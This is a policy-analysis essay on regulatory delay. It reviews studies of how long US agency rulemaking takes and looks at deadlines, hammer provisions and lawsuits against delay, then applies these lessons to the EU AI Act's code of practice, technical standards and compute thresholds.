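Many legal scholars blame procedure for slow rulemaking. According to the "ossification" thesis, which the law professor Thomas McGarity set out in 1992, courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements that agencies need years to finish a rule and often avoid making one. Supporters of the thesis blame the courts most, for demanding ever more detailed explanations. If they are right, much of the delay is not strategic, although anyone who wants to delay a rule further can exploit the same requirements.

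Researchers who counted rules found less ossification than the thesis predicts. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese summarised several of their studies in 2012 for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship. Cornelius Kerwin and Scott Furlong analysed 150 EPA rules in 1992 and found almost no meaningful link between White House review and the time a rule took. Stuart Shapiro compared states with different procedures and found that party politics affected the pace of rulemaking but procedure did not.

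In *Ossification Revisited*, William Jordan examined 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back to agencies, and concluded that the remands did not significantly hinder the agencies in achieving their goals. But he also accepts that the prospect of court review may discourage agencies from attempting complex rules, an effect that a study of rules that reached a court cannot measure.

O'Connell (2008), in *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*, used agencies' own reports from 1983 to 2003. For ten of the busiest agencies, the average time from proposal to final rule ranged from 244 days at the Commerce Department to 761 at Health and Human Services. All but Health and Human Services averaged less than two years. O'Connell concluded that rulemaking was not greatly ossified, but noted that agencies increasingly used procedures that let them skip advance public comment. They would have little reason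 to do so if the ordinary procedure were quick and easy.

In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) analysed 14,495 rules that federal agencies began between 1988 and 2006. Surprisingly, they found that rules subject to White House review tended to finish sooner than others. Review was associated with further delay only for the relatively few rules that had already been pending for much longer than usual. They suggest that agencies pay more attention to a rule the White House will read, but that review slows a rule that is already stuck for other reasons. A company that wants to obstruct a rule would be most interested in these long-pending rules.

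Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, then compared the Interior Department's rules before and after 1975, about when ossification is supposed to have set in. The department proposed and completed over 50% more rules a year in the later period, and it still finished about 88% of its proposals, compared with 89% before. But the rules took longer:

| Time since proposal | Share completed, proposals up to 1975 | Share completed, proposals from 1976 to 1990 |
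|---|---|---|
| 200 days | About 80% | About 40% |
| One year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Two years | Over 90% | About 90% |

Yackee and Yackee still considered the evidence for ossification fairly weak, because the department kept producing many rules and finished most of them within a year. That conclusion seems to understate how much the procedure slows rulemaking. The share of rules finished within 200 days fell by half, and the department's higher output had other causes. For example, the Fish and Wildlife Service issued far more rules after the Endangered Species Act of 1973 gave it a large new task. An agency with more laws to carry out may publish more rules even if each one has become harder to finish.

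Richard Pierce, a law professor who supports the ossification thesis, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that it had never been about routine rules, while admitting to having sometimes described it too broadly. Pierce thinks the problem affects the hundred or so rules a year with the largest economic effects, which are too few to show up in an average of thousands.

Pierce also objected that the studies count only the time after a proposal is published. A proposal has to be nearly final by then, because courts reject final rules that the proposal did not foreshadow. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters had studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants and found an average of four years of work before the proposal and one and a half after it. At that ratio, a rule issued two years after its proposal takes more than seven years in total.

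Applying the EPA's ratio to the Interior Department's rules is risky because limits on toxic air pollutants are unusually technical and contested. Pierce argues that the courts had already burdened rulemaking before 1975 and that two Supreme Court decisions, in 1973 and 1978, removed part of the burden. If so, the courts are a less obvious explanation for the Interior Department's slowdown after 1975.

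### How long important rules take

Pierce acknowledged that no one had systematically studied a large set of high-stakes rules. The campaign group Public Citizen later supplied some of the missing figures in *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016). It reported that "economically significant" rules, the category Pierce had in mind, took 2.4 years on average over two decades. Those completed in 2015 took 3.4 years, and those completed in the first half of 2016 took 3.8.

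The length of a rulemaking depends heavily on when the count begins and which rules it includes:

| Rules | Start of the count | Average time to final rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules with a published proposal, ten busy agencies | Proposal | 8 to 25 months, depending on the agency | O'Connell |
| 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollutants | Beginning of the agency's work | About 5.5 years | Pierce |
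| Economically significant rules, all agencies | First listing on the government's regulatory agenda | 2.4 years | Public Citizen |
| Economically significant OSHA rules | First listing on the agenda | 12.5 years | Public Citizen |

The rise in 2015 and 2016 may reflect agencies finishing old rules rather than working more slowly. Public Citizen grouped the rules by the year they were completed, and agencies tend to clear old work before a president leaves. OSHA's silica standard, for instance, was completed in 2016 after more than 19 years. A few rules like that can raise a year's average considerably.

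Public Citizen also found that economically significant rules took twice as long, 4.4 years, when the agency published an "advance notice" asking for views before drafting a proposal. *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking*, an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, points out that the extra step may cause the delay, or agencies may use it mainly for rules they already expect to be difficult. The article also estimates that formal White House review accounts for only about 6% of the time an economically significant rule takes. That estimate excludes the time agencies spend preparing for the review or negotiating informally beforehand.

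Some of the slowness comes from management. Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, tracked the jobs of the officials listed as contacts for economically significant rules over four years. Agencies finished rules sooner when they closely involved more types of staff.

An agency can also take years to propose a rule. Between 1950 and 1987, Congress passed 348 laws that gave the Interior Department new powers to make rules. Of these, 69 required the department to act and 279 only permitted it to. Within a year of a law's passage, the department had proposed a rule under about half of the laws that required action, but under fewer than a fifth of those that only permitted it. After four years, the shares were about 60% and 25%.

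When the department had a choice, its staffing, workload and experience affected how soon it acted. Single-party control of Congress and the White House when the law passed had no detectable effect. This suggests many of the waits had ordinary causes, and some of the laws may never have needed a rule.

### Why the averages cannot settle intent

A rule that companies want to stop usually has other features that slow it down. It is expensive, so the agency needs more economic analysis. The science is often disputed, people send more comments, and the agency writes a longer explanation because it expects a lawsuit. The White House also takes more interest. Researchers can adjust for the length of a rule or the number of comments, but opponents may have generated many of those comments, so treating them as a sign of complexity could hide deliberate delay.

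The rules that agencies never propose are an even greater problem. Consider a hypothetical agency that plans 90 routine rules that take one year each and ten contested rules that take five years each, for an average of 1.4 years. If opponents persuade it to drop all ten contested rules before proposing them, the average falls to one year, so successful obstruction makes the agency look faster.

Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they could not test for this effect in their study of the Interior Department. The EPA's list of "chemicals of concern", which stayed at the White House for more than three years, would not appear in data that begin with a published proposal. The formaldehyde assessment would not appear either, because it was never a rule. The studies therefore show that ordinary rulemaking is not hopelessly slow, but they provide little evidence of how often companies block the rules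 they most dislike.

### Signs that a delay is deliberate

Evidence of strategy usually has to come from individual cases. The clearest American example is the slowdown in White House reviews of rules around the 2012 election. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) took an average of 50 days to review a rule between 1994 and 2011, 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013, according to Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013). Several senior agency employees told the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, that reviews had slowed because of concern about issuing costly or controversial rules before the November election.

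A former EPA official quoted by Common Dreams (2013) similarly said that, as the election approached, agency staff heard that the White House had little interest in new rules. The high figure for 2013 also fits this account, even though the election was over, because a review counts towards the average only when it ends. A staff shortage could also explain the numbers, but the officials' statements make the political explanation much more convincing.

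Elections can also speed up rulemaking. O'Connell's estimates imply that agencies complete about 42% more rules between November and mid-January at the end of a presidency than in the same weeks of other years. A company that delays a rule into that period therefore runs some risk that the agency will hurry to finish it.

Other signs come from how participants behave while the text is still changing. A company that announces its refusal before the text is final cannot be objecting to the final wording. If it raises a new objection each time officials resolve an old one, it may want delay more than changes to the text. A request for delay is also suspicious when it cites a gap that the requester helped create. Internal documents are the strongest evidence because they can show what a company wanted, but they seldom become public.

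Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so its value as evidence depends on how much more common it is in deliberate delays than in ordinary ones. As an invented example, if half of all late rules are late on purpose, and people ask for more time because guidance is missing in 90% of those cases and 60% of the others, such a request raises the probability that a delay is deliberate only from 50% to 60%. If early refusals occur in 30% of deliberate delays and 5% of ordinary ones, an early refusal raises it from 50% to about 86%. A complaint about missing documents is therefore weak evidence of strategy when the documents really are missing, because such complaints are then common in ordinary delays too.

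Meta came closest to an early refusal of the EU's code of practice. Months before the final text was released, it threatened not to sign. According to one account, however, it only demanded significant changes, which would be ordinary bargaining. The identical wording in Google's and Microsoft's papers suggests that the two companies coordinated on the code's content, not its timetable.

Google and Meta also asked for a delay after months of objecting to drafts of the code. By then, the lack of a finished code had become one of the arguments for waiting, so it looks as if the companies created a reason for the delay they wanted. Hundreds of other participants also sent comments, though, and the drafters had wanted more time. There is good evidence that companies used the drafting rounds to weaken the text, but much weaker evidence that they deliberately made the code late.

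Ordinary slowness explains the delay in the technical standards better than strategy does, since standards under other EU laws have also been late. The committee's working documents are confidential, so a company could have slowed the work without leaving a public trace, but so far nothing shows that one did.

The postponement of the high-risk duties was deliberate, because companies asked for it publicly and legislators voted for it. The dispute is about whether late preparations were the real reason or an excuse. When the Commission proposed the extra time, an industry group complained that the proposal left the threshold for the most capable models unchanged. Companies had asked for simpler rules as well as more time from the beginning, so the complaint was not necessarily a new demand prompted by the concession.

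The public authorities, more than the companies, fit the pattern of citing a gap they created themselves as a reason for delay. National governments named their supervisors late, then voted for a postponement that their lateness had helped to justify. The Commission missed its own deadline for guidelines while legislators were negotiating the postponement it had proposed. Overwork could also explain this record, and there is no sign that anyone held work back. An electoral motive is also hard to see at the European level, since the new dates come before the 2029 European Parliament election.

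### When waiting is the better choice

Deliberate delay can be good policy. In 2014, the law professors Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule defended agencies' freedom to say "not now." An agency usually has far too few staff to write every rule it could issue, so working on one means postponing another. It may also have good reason to wait for better evidence or for a technology to settle. Sunstein and Vermeule accept that an agency cannot defer a decision when Congress has ordered it to act, and that its reasons for waiting must not be arbitrary.

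Sunstein ran OIRA for more than two years while the list of chemicals was stuck there, so he had a stake in the question. But the argument about priorities is sound. For example, OSHA moved staff from other standards to its ergonomics rule, which Congress then overturned, so deferring that rule might have protected more workers.

An agency's argument for delay works best when the agency says what it is postponing the rule for. Outsiders can check a year later whether "we are finishing the silica standard first" was true, while "the issue needs more study" could justify waiting forever. If the agency is waiting for evidence, the evidence also has to arrive while it is still useful, which is more likely for a study of how employers use hiring software than for detailed tests of one AI model.

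It also matters who bears the risk during the delay. A government can more easily justify postponing a paperwork requirement than a limit on a carcinogen, because no later rule can undo the exposure. If the likely harm is serious, a temporary or partial measure may give people some protection while officials keep learning.

The EU's quality management standard for AI is a modest example of useful waiting. The five months between the failed vote on the draft and the successful one had a defined purpose, to settle specific objections, and the national bodies that had raised them could vote on the result.

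## Deadlines, automatic consequences and lawsuits against delay

Lawmakers can act against a delay without proving that anyone intended it. The weakest legal tool is the general duty of American agencies to finish their work "within a reasonable time". A fixed deadline is stronger because a court can immediately tell when an agency has missed it. The strongest tool is a hammer provision, a clause that triggers an automatic consequence, such as a ban, if the authority is late.

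### Fixed deadlines

Congress sets a deadline for only about 8% of rulemakings. The Congressional Research Service, citing *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008), reports that agencies met the deadline in only 27% of cases. Even so, rules with a deadline finished about 100 days sooner than other rules, all else being equal. The average rulemaking took 511 days. *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation* (Wu, 2025) found that agencies finished an average of 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days for significant rules.

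Other counts found that agencies missed a slightly smaller share of their deadlines. The R Street Institute's *Study* found that they missed more than 1,400 between 1995 and 2014, about half of the total. It attributed this to unrealistic dates and the lack of any consequence for missing them.

Some deadlines were never realistic. By Wu's account, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required agencies to write more than 400 rules within a year. By May 2023 they had written 224, and not all of those were final. Legislators who set an impossible deadline can tell voters they have acted and later blame the agency for missing it.

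The 100 days may also overstate what a deadline does by itself. *A Race for the Regs* reports that Congress is more likely to set deadlines when one party controls both Congress and the White House, and that agencies finish rules faster in those years with or without a deadline. Deadlines added to the speed, but a study that ignored party control would overstate their effect.

Deadlines appear to have had a larger effect on the 58 workplace standards that GAO examined. The nine with timetables set by Congress or a court took an average of 55 months, while the other 49 took about 100. But nine is a small number, and for at least three of them Congress also saved time by excusing OSHA from some of the usual steps, such as taking comments on a proposal.

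### Suing a slow agency

A deadline is useful mainly because it helps someone sue. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by a delay ask a court to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". If Congress has set no date, most courts decide what is unreasonable with six considerations from a 1984 case, *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, known as the TRAC factors:

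1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. A timetable set by Congress can show what is reasonable.
3. Courts tolerate less delay when health is at stake than when only money is.
4. The court considers what other work the agency would have to put off.
5. It also considers whose interests the delay harms, and how much.
6. A delay can be unreasonable even if the agency did nothing improper.

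Under the sixth factor, plaintiffs don't have to prove a motive, which is difficult, although evidence of bad faith helps them. The length of the delay usually matters most. The Congressional Research Service cites a survey of cases in which courts often found delays of more than two or three years unreasonable, but the results vary widely. In the TRAC case, the court accepted a five-year delay in deciding whether the telephone company AT&T owed its customers refunds, because the agency promised to move quickly. A year earlier, the same court had found three years too long for a rule on ethylene oxide, a gas that endangers workers, and ordered OSHA to publish a proposal within 30 days. One critic says judges can use the test to justify almost any conclusion.

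A missed deadline strengthens the plaintiff's case, but how much depends on the court. Federal appeals courts in the western United States have held that they must order an agency to act when it misses a deadline. The appeals court in Washington, DC, which hears many cases against agencies, still weighs the six factors. It once refused to order the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act on a drug company's application that the agency had held past a 180-day limit. The FDA was late with every such application, so an order would only have moved this company ahead of the others in the queue.

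A plaintiff who wins a lawsuit over delay gets only a deadline, because the Supreme Court has held that judges can compel an agency to act but cannot tell it what to decide. An agency that dislikes a law can therefore obey the order by issuing a weak rule, and the plaintiff then has to file a second lawsuit to challenge the rule's content. Judges can punish officials who openly defy an order, but Wu notes that they rarely do and have briefly jailed federal officials on only four known occasions.

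Many of the worst delays never reach this stage, because a court can compel only a specific action that the law requires. The law allowed the EPA to publish its list of "chemicals of concern" but did not require it to, so nobody could sue to make the White House release the list. A statutory deadline can also limit delay at the White House. In a 1986 case about an EPA waste rule (Environmental Law Reporter, 1986), the government argued that the court had no power over White House reviewers who held a rule past its legal date. The court disagreed, and said it could stop officials who exceeded their authority from interfering with the EPA's duty.

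Lawsuits against delay work better for chemical regulation than for AI regulation, because the computation needed for a given AI capability falls quickly. Ho and colleagues estimate that it falls by a factor of six each year. At that rate, if a court waits two or three years before it calls a delay unreasonable, the computation needed will have fallen by a factor of 36 to 216 before the agency receives an order.

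### The 1984 hazardous waste law

By 1984 Congress had lost patience with the EPA, which had taken years to write rules for hazardous waste while dumps leaked into groundwater. Congress amended the waste law to give the agency between 24 and 66 months, depending on the waste, to decide whether companies could safely dispose of it on land (Conner, 1984, *Congress in 1984*). If the EPA missed the deadline for a waste, the law would in most cases ban its disposal on land.

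A chemical company gains from a slow agency as long as it can keep using its landfill, but under the 1984 law it would lose the landfill if the EPA was late. Porter (1986), then the EPA official in charge of waste, wrote that the hammers were typically "more draconian" than the agency's normal requirements. Companies therefore had good reason to want the EPA to issue its own rule on time.

The amendments contained 76 deadlines, only eight of which had "hammers", consequences that took effect automatically if the EPA missed the deadline. GAO's *Hazardous Waste* (1988) reports that by April 1988 the EPA had finished the work for three of the four expired hammer deadlines and 24 of the 62 other expired deadlines. For the fourth hammer deadline, it had decided 147 of 150 petitions from companies that wanted their waste taken off the hazardous list. The temporary exemptions for the remaining three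 petitions ended automatically, so no one had to sue.

Four deadlines are too few to prove much, but the rest of the land disposal programme is a better test because Congress set different consequences for different groups of waste. For two groups, it chose what the EPA called a "soft hammer". If the agency was late, companies could keep using landfills that met certain technical standards, provided they certified that they had no practical alternative. They could do so only until May 1990, when the full ban would apply.

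| Wastes | EPA's deadline | Consequence of missing it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Ban | EPA issued the rule |
| Other specified wastes | July 1987 | Ban | EPA issued the rule |
| First third of the remaining wastes | August 1988 | Soft hammer | EPA left some wastes without standards |
| Second third | June 1989 | Soft hammer | EPA left some wastes without standards |
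| Final third, and any left over | 8 May 1990 | Ban | EPA issued the rule that day |
| Wastes listed after 1984 | Six months after listing | None | EPA missed the deadline and was sued |

EPA documents show that the agency met deadlines backed by an automatic ban and missed those with milder consequences. A June 1989 rule set standards for some of the wastes that had fallen under the soft hammer the previous August (EPA 1989), and the final 1990 rule, announced on the last possible day, covered the rest (EPA 1990). For wastes listed later, the agency agreed to a new schedule only after the Environmental Defense Fund sued, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*. It then needed four more sets of rules, issued between 1991 and 1998. The groups of waste differed in other ways, however, and the EPA may have worked hardest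 on the most dangerous ones whatever the penalty.

Other work suffered. The EPA estimated that about 2,500 of the country's 5,000 hazardous waste facilities might be leaking, but the law set no deadline for cleaning them up. GAO found very little progress and warned that the cleanup could last until at least 2025. About 800 of the sites might have to move to Superfund, the federal programme for contaminated land, where taxpayers could have to pay for part of the cleanup. The agency also fell behind in supervising landfill closures, which are one of the last chances to make owners pay for future damage. The director of the waste office, who had suspended work on listing several chemicals to save staff time, said the deadlines had made it harder to respond to new priorities.

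GAO concluded that the deadlines had produced mixed results and recommended that the EPA set its own measurable goals instead. That seems optimistic, since Congress had added the deadlines because the EPA was slow without them. But the neglected cleanups do count against the deadlines, since a hammer can speed up one rule by delaying work that protects more people.

### When the proposal becomes the rule

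Congress included a milder hammer provision in the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990. If the FDA did not issue final rules on food labels within 24 months, its own proposed rules would become binding.

Under this arrangement, opponents could gain nothing by stalling after the proposal came out. A food company that objected to a proposed label had to persuade the FDA to change it before the deadline, or else use that label. *Congressional Control over Agency Rulemaking* (Magill 1995) found that the hammer considerably strengthened the FDA's position towards both the food industry and other parts of the executive branch. White House reviewers can normally weaken a rule by holding it, but holding this one past the deadline would have put the FDA's proposal into effect.

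According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of Magill's findings, the FDA substantially met the deadline, which was unusual for an agency that habitually missed them. It did so by neglecting other duties and passing decisions to junior staff, and it arguably had too little time to settle some scientific questions. The FDA already wanted to overhaul food labels, whereas an agency that opposed the law could have published a weak proposal and waited for it to become final.

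Wu concludes from cases like these that penalties work best when Congress suspects an agency of shirking and the agency has enough staff, or when Congress accepts that other work will suffer. If the agency is willing but overstretched, Wu prefers a reward, such as less demanding court review for rules that arrive on time. American courts do not do this now. Wu found 103 federal appeals decisions that mentioned both deadlines and this kind of review, and only two suggested that judges might be more lenient because an agency had hurried. An agency that rushes to meet a deadline therefore risks losing the rule in court.

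### A missed deadline that lets states act

When Congress amended the chemicals law, TSCA, in 2016, it added a consequence for missed EPA deadlines that falls mainly on industry. Under the U.S. Code, states may not restrict a high-priority chemical while the EPA is evaluating its risks. This ban starts when the EPA defines the scope of the evaluation and ends when the agency publishes the result or its deadline expires, whichever comes first.

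Bloomberg Law's *Delays in EPA's Chemical Risk Analyses Invite State Regulations* reported in May 2026 that the EPA had missed a key deadline, leaving states free to regulate more than a dozen chemicals. The deadline was probably the one for risk evaluations. Chemical manufacturers now face a possible patchwork of state rules. Michal Freedhoff, who helped negotiate the 2016 law, recalls in Holland & Knight's *In the Headlines* (2026) that they supported it partly to avoid such a patchwork.

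The clause makes delay risky for a manufacturer that wants a slow evaluation, because if the EPA is late, the company may have to deal with several states instead of one federal agency. The clause also costs the EPA nothing to administer and doesn't ban any product by itself, so legislators have less reason to repeal it quickly.

So far the threat seems mild. Few states have developed such rules for the chemicals concerned. A state needs scientists and lawyers to regulate a chemical, and its restrictions may not last. *Pre-emption question* (Washington State Department of Health, 2025) notes that final EPA action on a high-priority chemical can override state restrictions. A company that expects most states to do nothing may still prefer to wait. The clause would put more pressure on companies where large states already have laws and staff, as California and New York do for advanced AI models.

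### Europe's rule for chemicals without data

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, has applied since 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit safety information before selling it. Article 5, which bars sales without registration, is headed "No data, no market". The law requires more information for larger quantities.

Legislators could not apply this requirement to every existing chemical at once without closing factories, so they staggered the deadlines. Companies had until 2010 to register the substances used in the largest volumes and some of the most dangerous ones, until 2013 for a middle group, and until 2018 for the rest. By then, they had registered more than 21,000 substances. In the United States, where the EPA had to demand tests itself, it had required them for no more than a few hundred existing chemicals in 35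 years. The comparison somewhat overstates Europe's lead, because a registration may rely on old studies or data from similar substances, while the American figure counts only tests the EPA ordered.

REACH got companies to register on time, but many submitted incomplete information. The law originally required the European Chemicals Agency to check only 5% of registrations, and the Commission later raised this to 20%. A company with a poor file could usually keep selling while officials asked for more information. Restricting a dangerous substance still takes years of committee work, during which sales continue. The default removed the delay from registration, but companies that wanted more time could seek it in later steps.

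### *Sweden v Commission*

An EU institution can also be sued for failing to act. The best-known case about a late rule concerned chemicals that disrupt hormones. A 2012 law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect sprays, required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying these chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, saying that its draft criteria had drawn criticism and that it first needed to study their economic impact.

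Sweden sued the Commission in July 2014, with support from several other governments, the Parliament and the Council. In December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled for Sweden in case T-521/14, holding that the Commission had a clear and unconditional duty to meet the deadline. The court found that the law did not require an impact assessment, and that even a compulsory one would not have excused the delay.

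The court could declare that the Commission had broken the law, but it could not write the criteria or fine the Commission for being late. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, 21 months after the judgment, and they began to apply in June 2018, four and a half years after the original deadline.

Until the criteria existed, the biocides law by default treated chemicals in certain categories of suspected carcinogens and reproductive toxins as hormone disruptors. This gave people some protection, but it did not seem to hurry the Commission, which could tolerate the temporary test.

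A government could in principle have brought a similar case when the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk AI. If the case had moved at the same speed as the Swedish one, a judgment would have come in the second half of 2027, shortly before the postponed duties begin. Many governments also wanted the postponement, so it is unclear which of them would have sued.

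### The AI Act's two fallback powers

The AI Act lets the Commission substitute its own rules if the code of practice or the technical standards are late. Under Article 56(9), if no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could issue binding common rules for providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" for high-risk systems if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss its deadline or deliver something unsuitable, and if no adequate standard is likely to appear within a reasonable time. A company that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of compliance as one that follows a harmonised standard.

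The Commission never had to use its power to issue rules in place of the code. The drafters missed the legal deadline of 2 May, but Article 56(9) allowed three more months before the Commission could step in, and they finished within that time. The extra time was probably sensible, since it let them complete a nearly finished text, but it also meant that missing the first deadline had no consequence. If the code had failed on 2 August, the Commission would still have had to draft its own rules and put them to a committee of national governments while the duties were already in force.

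The power over standards was more promising. Kroet reports in *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in April 2025 that the Commission might offer "temporary alternative solutions" if the standards were late. The Commission has used a similar power before, for example in 2022, when it adopted common specifications for certain high-risk medical tests. Such specifications for AI could have spared makers of facial recognition systems an outside assessment.

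But the Commission chose to give the standards committee more time, which weakened any argument that the committee had failed to deliver. The Commission would have needed many of the same scarce experts to write its own specifications, and the standards organisations might have resented a competing text after years of work.

Both articles also provide that the Commission "may" act, which leaves the decision to an institution with its own reasons to wait. Neither article contains the replacement text, so using the power would have started another procedure. The waste law, by contrast, had its ban written in advance, and the food labelling law had a published proposal as its fallback. When the AI standards were late, the Commission found it easier to propose new dates, in what became the Digital Omnibus on AI, than to write technical specifications.

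### A hammer for a late AI code

The food labelling law suggests how legislators could have written a stronger Article 56(9):

*If the AI Office has not approved a code of practice by 2 May 2025, the most recent published draft shall bind all providers of general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2025 until the Office approves a code.*

If the latest draft had automatically become binding on 2 May 2025, companies would have been bound by the third draft, published on 11 March. It included some checks on training data obtained from others, which the final code dropped. Companies that opposed those checks would have had 52 days to get them removed, and delay after that would have worked against them. The Commission would also have had less need to persuade companies to sign, because the draft would have applied to them anyway.

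The clause would have changed the earlier drafts too. The drafters used the first two partly to try out ideas, such as the performance indicators. If any draft might have become law, companies would have fought those ideas harder and the drafters might not have proposed them. The default would also have suited some participants better than others. STM, the publishers' association, preferred no code to the third draft, but would have faced that draft as binding rules.

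The EU treaties also do not let private experts write binding law, and the code's drafters were independent experts. To make the draft binding, legislators would have had to require the Commission to adopt it formally, and the Commission could have missed that deadline too. Alternatively, legislators could have put a short set of fallback rules in the Act itself. Those would have been legally safer, but they would have been written in 2024, before anyone had drafted the code.

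A harsher clause could copy the waste law and ban new models with systemic risk from the EU market until a code was ready. The code came 69 days after its legal deadline. Under such a ban, European customers would probably have waited seven weeks for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. Anthropic would have had a strong reason to want the code finished, but a competitor whose best model was already on sale might have benefited from the wait and could have prolonged it by raising more objections.

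The bigger problem is that legislators can repeal a ban before it takes effect. If C is what the default would cost companies each month and r is the chance that legislators remove it first, the pressure on companies to finish is roughly (1 − r)·C. In an invented example, a ban that would cost companies €50 million a month but has a 90% chance of repeal has an expected cost of €5 million a month. A binding draft that would cost them €10 million a month but has a 20% chance of repeal has an expected cost of €8 million a month, so the milder default would put more pressure on companies.

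Repeal is a realistic prospect in Brussels. In 2025, EU legislators postponed corporate sustainability reporting duties less than seven weeks after the Commission proposed the delay, so they could have lifted a ban on new AI models well within those 69 days. The US government was already pressing the Commission to pause the Act, and a ban on the newest American models would have given it a much stronger grievance.

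The automatic bans in American waste law, known as hammers, stayed in force until their deadlines, even though they could have imposed very large costs. Congress deeply distrusted the EPA's leaders at the time, and the agency could prevent each ban by issuing a rule, which it mostly did. Companies therefore had an easier way to avoid the bans than seeking repeal. Congress was less willing to keep strict requirements once they were about to apply. In the 1990s a court ruling forced the EPA to require stricter treatment of certain wastewaters, and EPA (1996) said it would not have set those standards then without the ruling. Congress overrode them in March 1996, before the EPA had published the final rule.

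A default for an AI code would probably have to be a text that companies dislike but can accept, such as the March draft. Some of the delay came from the drafters' lack of time, and a default would not have made their work easier. It would have hurried only the companies that expected better terms in the final text.

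## Procedures and rules designed to lose less to delay

Hammer provisions punish delay, but lawmakers can also try to limit the damage from slow procedures. They can let officials update a rule without a new law, bring a rough rule into force while officials work on a better one, run consultations on stricter terms, or make the developer wait while someone checks its model.

### Thresholds that officials can change

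Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission change the compute threshold for systemic risk, now 10^25 operations, by a "delegated act". The Commission writes the change itself, and it takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. That isn't much faster than the hurried amendment of 2026, which took about eight months from proposal to law. The bigger advantage is that Parliament and the Council can only accept or reject a delegated act, not rewrite it or use it to reopen other parts of the law.

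The Commission can also impose the systemic-risk duties on a model below the threshold, after considering factors such as the model's test results and number of users. As of early December 2026, the Commission appears to have used neither power.

One reason may be that people disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. If it marks a fixed level of danger, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that efficiency improves sixfold each year, or 216-fold over three years, so a capability that took 10^25 operations in December 2023 would now take about 5 × 10^22. But the Act defines the capabilities that matter by comparison with the most advanced models, which improve every year. On that reading, the threshold should rise, as industry wanted in 2025. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold "when necessary" but sets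 no deadline for deciding whether a change is necessary, so the Commission can leave the question undecided.

California's SB 53 requires the state's technology department to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the department can only recommend changes, which legislators then have to pass. Combining this yearly review with the Commission's power to act would work better than either does alone.

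The code of practice changes more slowly. Its drafters recommended a full review at least every two years, which puts the first one around July 2027. To keep the code current between reviews, the safety chapter often commits companies to "state-of-the-art" methods instead of particular tests, so what they must do changes as testing improves. But the leading companies do much of the research on testing, so they have considerable influence over what counts as state of the art.

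### Duties triggered by what a model can do

A threshold based on capability would stay meaningful as training becomes more efficient. Any threshold is partly arbitrary, but LawAI, a legal research institute, defended thresholds in comments on a California report by pointing out that setting a speed limit at 65 miles an hour rather than 66 is arbitrary too.

It is harder to decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents Anthropic issued a day apart in November. In the first, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. In the second, a filing for investors, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based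 on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

Zinner notes that both can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about the company's research. But if a law had attached an expensive duty to this threshold, a company could have relied on the first document and ignored the second to postpone the duty. Anthropic chose the stricter reading under a voluntary policy, but companies might read a legal threshold less strictly.

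Outside measurement is of limited help. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. An authority enforcing a capability threshold could demand the confidential data, but it would still have to argue about what the data meant, as the EPA did for years over formaldehyde.

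Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favors capping the computing power that companies use for AI research (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). An authority could enforce such a cap without first agreeing with the company on how dangerous a model is. The cap would need updating, because better methods let researchers do more with the same computing power.

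### Rules that bind first and improve later

Lawmakers can use a crude measure until a better one is ready. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* quotes a proposed US bill from 2024 that sorted AI systems by their capacity to cause major security risks. Because nobody had agreed on how to measure this capacity, the bill set starting values. For example, a system trained with less than 10^24 operations would initially count as low-concern.

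An interim rule removes most of what a company gains by waiting. But the company can still hope to weaken the final version, and calling the rule provisional may encourage it to keep lobbying, since this signals that officials are willing to change the rule.

The US Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule shows how this can go wrong. In January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the department published an "interim final rule" limiting exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. Export controls are exempt from ordinary notice and comment, so the department could issue the rule first and take comments afterwards. But it gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the requirements. The chipmaker Nvidia and others campaigned against the rule, and on 13 May, two days before that period ended, the new administration announced that it would withdraw it. The change of president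 probably mattered at least as much as the lobbying. Still, the rule would have been harder to drop if it had already been binding for four months.

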